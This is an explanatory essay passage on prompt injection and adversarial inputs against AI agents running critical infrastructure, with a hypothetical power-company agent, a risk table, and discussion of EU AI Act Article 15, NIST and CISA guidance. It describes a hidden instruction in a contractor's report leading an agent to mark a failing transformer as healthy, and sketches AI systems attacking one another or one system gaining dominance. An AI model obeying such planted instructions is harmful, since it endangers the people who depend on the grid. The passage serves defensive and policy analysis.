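A little arithmetic shows why identifying the attacker matters so much. If an attack gains G, the victim identifies the attacker with probability a, and retaliation costs the attacker L, the attack is worth making whenever

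G > a · L.

If the victim is almost certain to identify the attacker, the harm from retaliation only has to be slightly greater than the attacker's gain. If the chance of identification is 10%, the harm has to be ten times the gain, and few people would believe a threat to answer a short blackout so severely. The victim might also blame the wrong country and start a conflict with it.

Adversarial inputs could make attribution even harder than it is for other cyberattacks. If a hidden instruction leads an agent to make a bad decision, the result may look like an ordinary mistake, and the victim may never realise there was an attacker. Good records of what the agent read would help if somebody examined them in time.

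Agreements would resemble arms control treaties. FAR.AI suggests that AI systems might go further than countries can, by modifying themselves so that they are provably unable to attack other signatories. Those signatories would have to verify that the modification had happened. Agreements also wouldn't restrain criminals, who wouldn't sign them.

The remaining possibility is that one AI system, or one group of countries, gets far enough ahead to defend itself against all the others. FAR.AI considers such concentrated power dangerous in itself, though perhaps less so than constant conflict. It compares the idea to the Baruch Plan, which would have given the United Nations a permanent monopoly over nuclear technology. That plan never came into force, which gives little reason to expect a similar arrangement for AI.

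If all of these fail, FAR.AI expects a bad outcome, since conflicts usually destroy more than the winner gains. But it allows that AI systems exploiting one another might mostly move wealth around, which would do less damage than a war. This is more plausible for banks than for power grids, because an attacker who blacks out a city doesn't get the electricity.

A hospital or a power company can't arrange any of these things for itself, but it can limit its models and try to learn from attacks. FAR.AI thinks that detecting exploitation and adapting to it may be easier than preventing it. But a system that learns from attacks also gives attackers some influence over its training data, so it needs protection against learning false lessons.

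### One agent from 2027 to 2042

Suppose a power company installs an AI agent in 2027 and expects to use it for 15 years. The agent reads fault reports, contractors' emails and grid measurements, schedules repair crews, and recommends which lines to switch. An attacker could hide an instruction in a contractor's report so that the agent marks a failing transformer as healthy.

The table compares three cases: a cure exists when the company buys the agent in 2027, a cure arrives in 2032, or no cure arrives. It assumes that testing and installing a new model takes three years in total. It also assumes that in the first case the company buys an agent that already has the cure, but doesn't trust it until 2030.

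| | Cure exists in 2027 | Cure arrives in 2032 | No cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in which the company must treat the agent as exploitable, if it can replace the model | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Years in which it must do so, if it can't replace the model | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| When the agent may switch lines without human approval | From 2030 | From 2035, with a new model | Never |
| Functions that always stay outside the model | Emergency shutdown and protective relays | Emergency shutdown and protective relays | Emergency shutdown and protective relays |

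The right to replace the model reduces exposure only if the cure comes late, which FAR.AI considered the most likely case. Weighting the three columns by its estimates of 20%, 45% and 35% gives an average of about 9.5 years of exposure with that right and 12.6 without it. FAR.AI didn't give calendar years, so 2032 is only a stand-in for "after advanced AI", and an optimist could choose 2029 instead.

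The bottom row is the same in every column because adversarial inputs are not the only reason to keep safety functions away from a language model. CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, citing their unreliability. They can invent facts even when no one is attacking them. A robust model could still misread an unusual storm, so the grid would still need protective relays to disconnect an overloaded line.

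The agent can take on work with smaller consequences earlier. It could schedule repair crews from the first day if a person can easily correct a bad schedule. Closing fault reports is riskier than it sounds, because a closed report may hide a dangerous transformer. The agent should close a report only when an independent sensor shows that the fault has gone.

Containment could reduce the company's risk by more than even a perfect cure in 2032, which would not reach the plant until 2035. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an unprotected agent has a 2% chance each year of causing serious damage under attack. Starting in 2027, the chance of serious damage would be about 15% over the eight years before the cure arrives, and 26% over 15 years without a cure. If ordinary software and human approval cut the yearly chance to 0.2% from 2027, the total over 15 years would be only about 3%,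 though real containment may work less well.

Some of the company's decisions are easier to change later than others. It can withdraw the agent's permissions in a few minutes, and it can replace a model on its own server if the contract allows it. Adding independent sensors to a thousand transformers will be much harder, as will rebuilding a control room designed for two people after years in which the agent did the work of ten.

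Much of this depends on the contract the company signs in 2027. CISA advises operators to settle in advance when they can disable AI features, and to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier. It also wants suppliers that discover signs that the AI can give bad advice to tell their customers. The company could add a right to install a different model and require the supplier to keep the interfaces documented so that another firm could install it.

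### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the law that most directly covers adversarial inputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, they must include measures against adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, although the article doesn't mention it by name.

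The article sets no minimum for robust accuracy and no maximum for attack success rate. Instead, the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) compares these provisions with machine learning research and finds shortcomings in them. One advantage of the vagueness is that the requirements can rise as defences improve, whereas a number chosen in 2024 might already be too low or impossible to reach.

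Article 15 also lets developers achieve robustness through backup systems and fail-safe plans. A power company could therefore comply even if nobody ever builds a model that is robust by itself.

These duties don't apply yet. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those systems were originally due to comply in August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices and aviation equipment, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards, so the missing measurements have already contributed to holding up the law.

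The agent in the example might escape the duties. An AI system in the power supply typically counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, and the amendment narrows that term to exclude systems intended only for purposes such as assisting users, automation or optimising performance. A supplier could describe an agent that schedules crews and recommends switching in those terms. White & Case adds that the exclusion applies if a failure would create no risk to health or safety, so a regulator could reply that the agent isn't excluded because it might cause a blackout if fooled. The answer may depend on whether the regulator considers only the agent's ordinary failures or also what an attacker could make it do.

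The installation date also matters because the Act's original wording, reproduced by SpringLex, exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the rules applied, unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the amendment as clarifying this grace period, not removing it. An agent installed in the spring of 2027 would probably qualify and could remain exempt until 2042. If it were intended for a public authority, it would still have to comply by August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

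This exemption might discourage the company from replacing its model with a more robust one. If the replacement counts as a significant change in design, the company would have to meet all the requirements for a new high-risk system because it made its old one safer. Regulators could remove this disincentive by stating that a purely protective upgrade doesn't end the exemption.

NIST's catalogue has no legal force. It sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the AI's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, which helps a company work out what might go wrong. An attacker might want to stop the agent in the example from working, change its decisions or steal plans of the grid. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the organisation and the use.

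CISA's guidance is voluntary too, but much closer to what a plant engineer needs. It recommends sending data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in, and keeping a person involved wherever AI controls equipment, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also notes that current AI standards mostly deal with office computing. Operators should expect incidents despite their precautions, and their emergency plans should say how to bypass or replace the AI while keeping the plant running.
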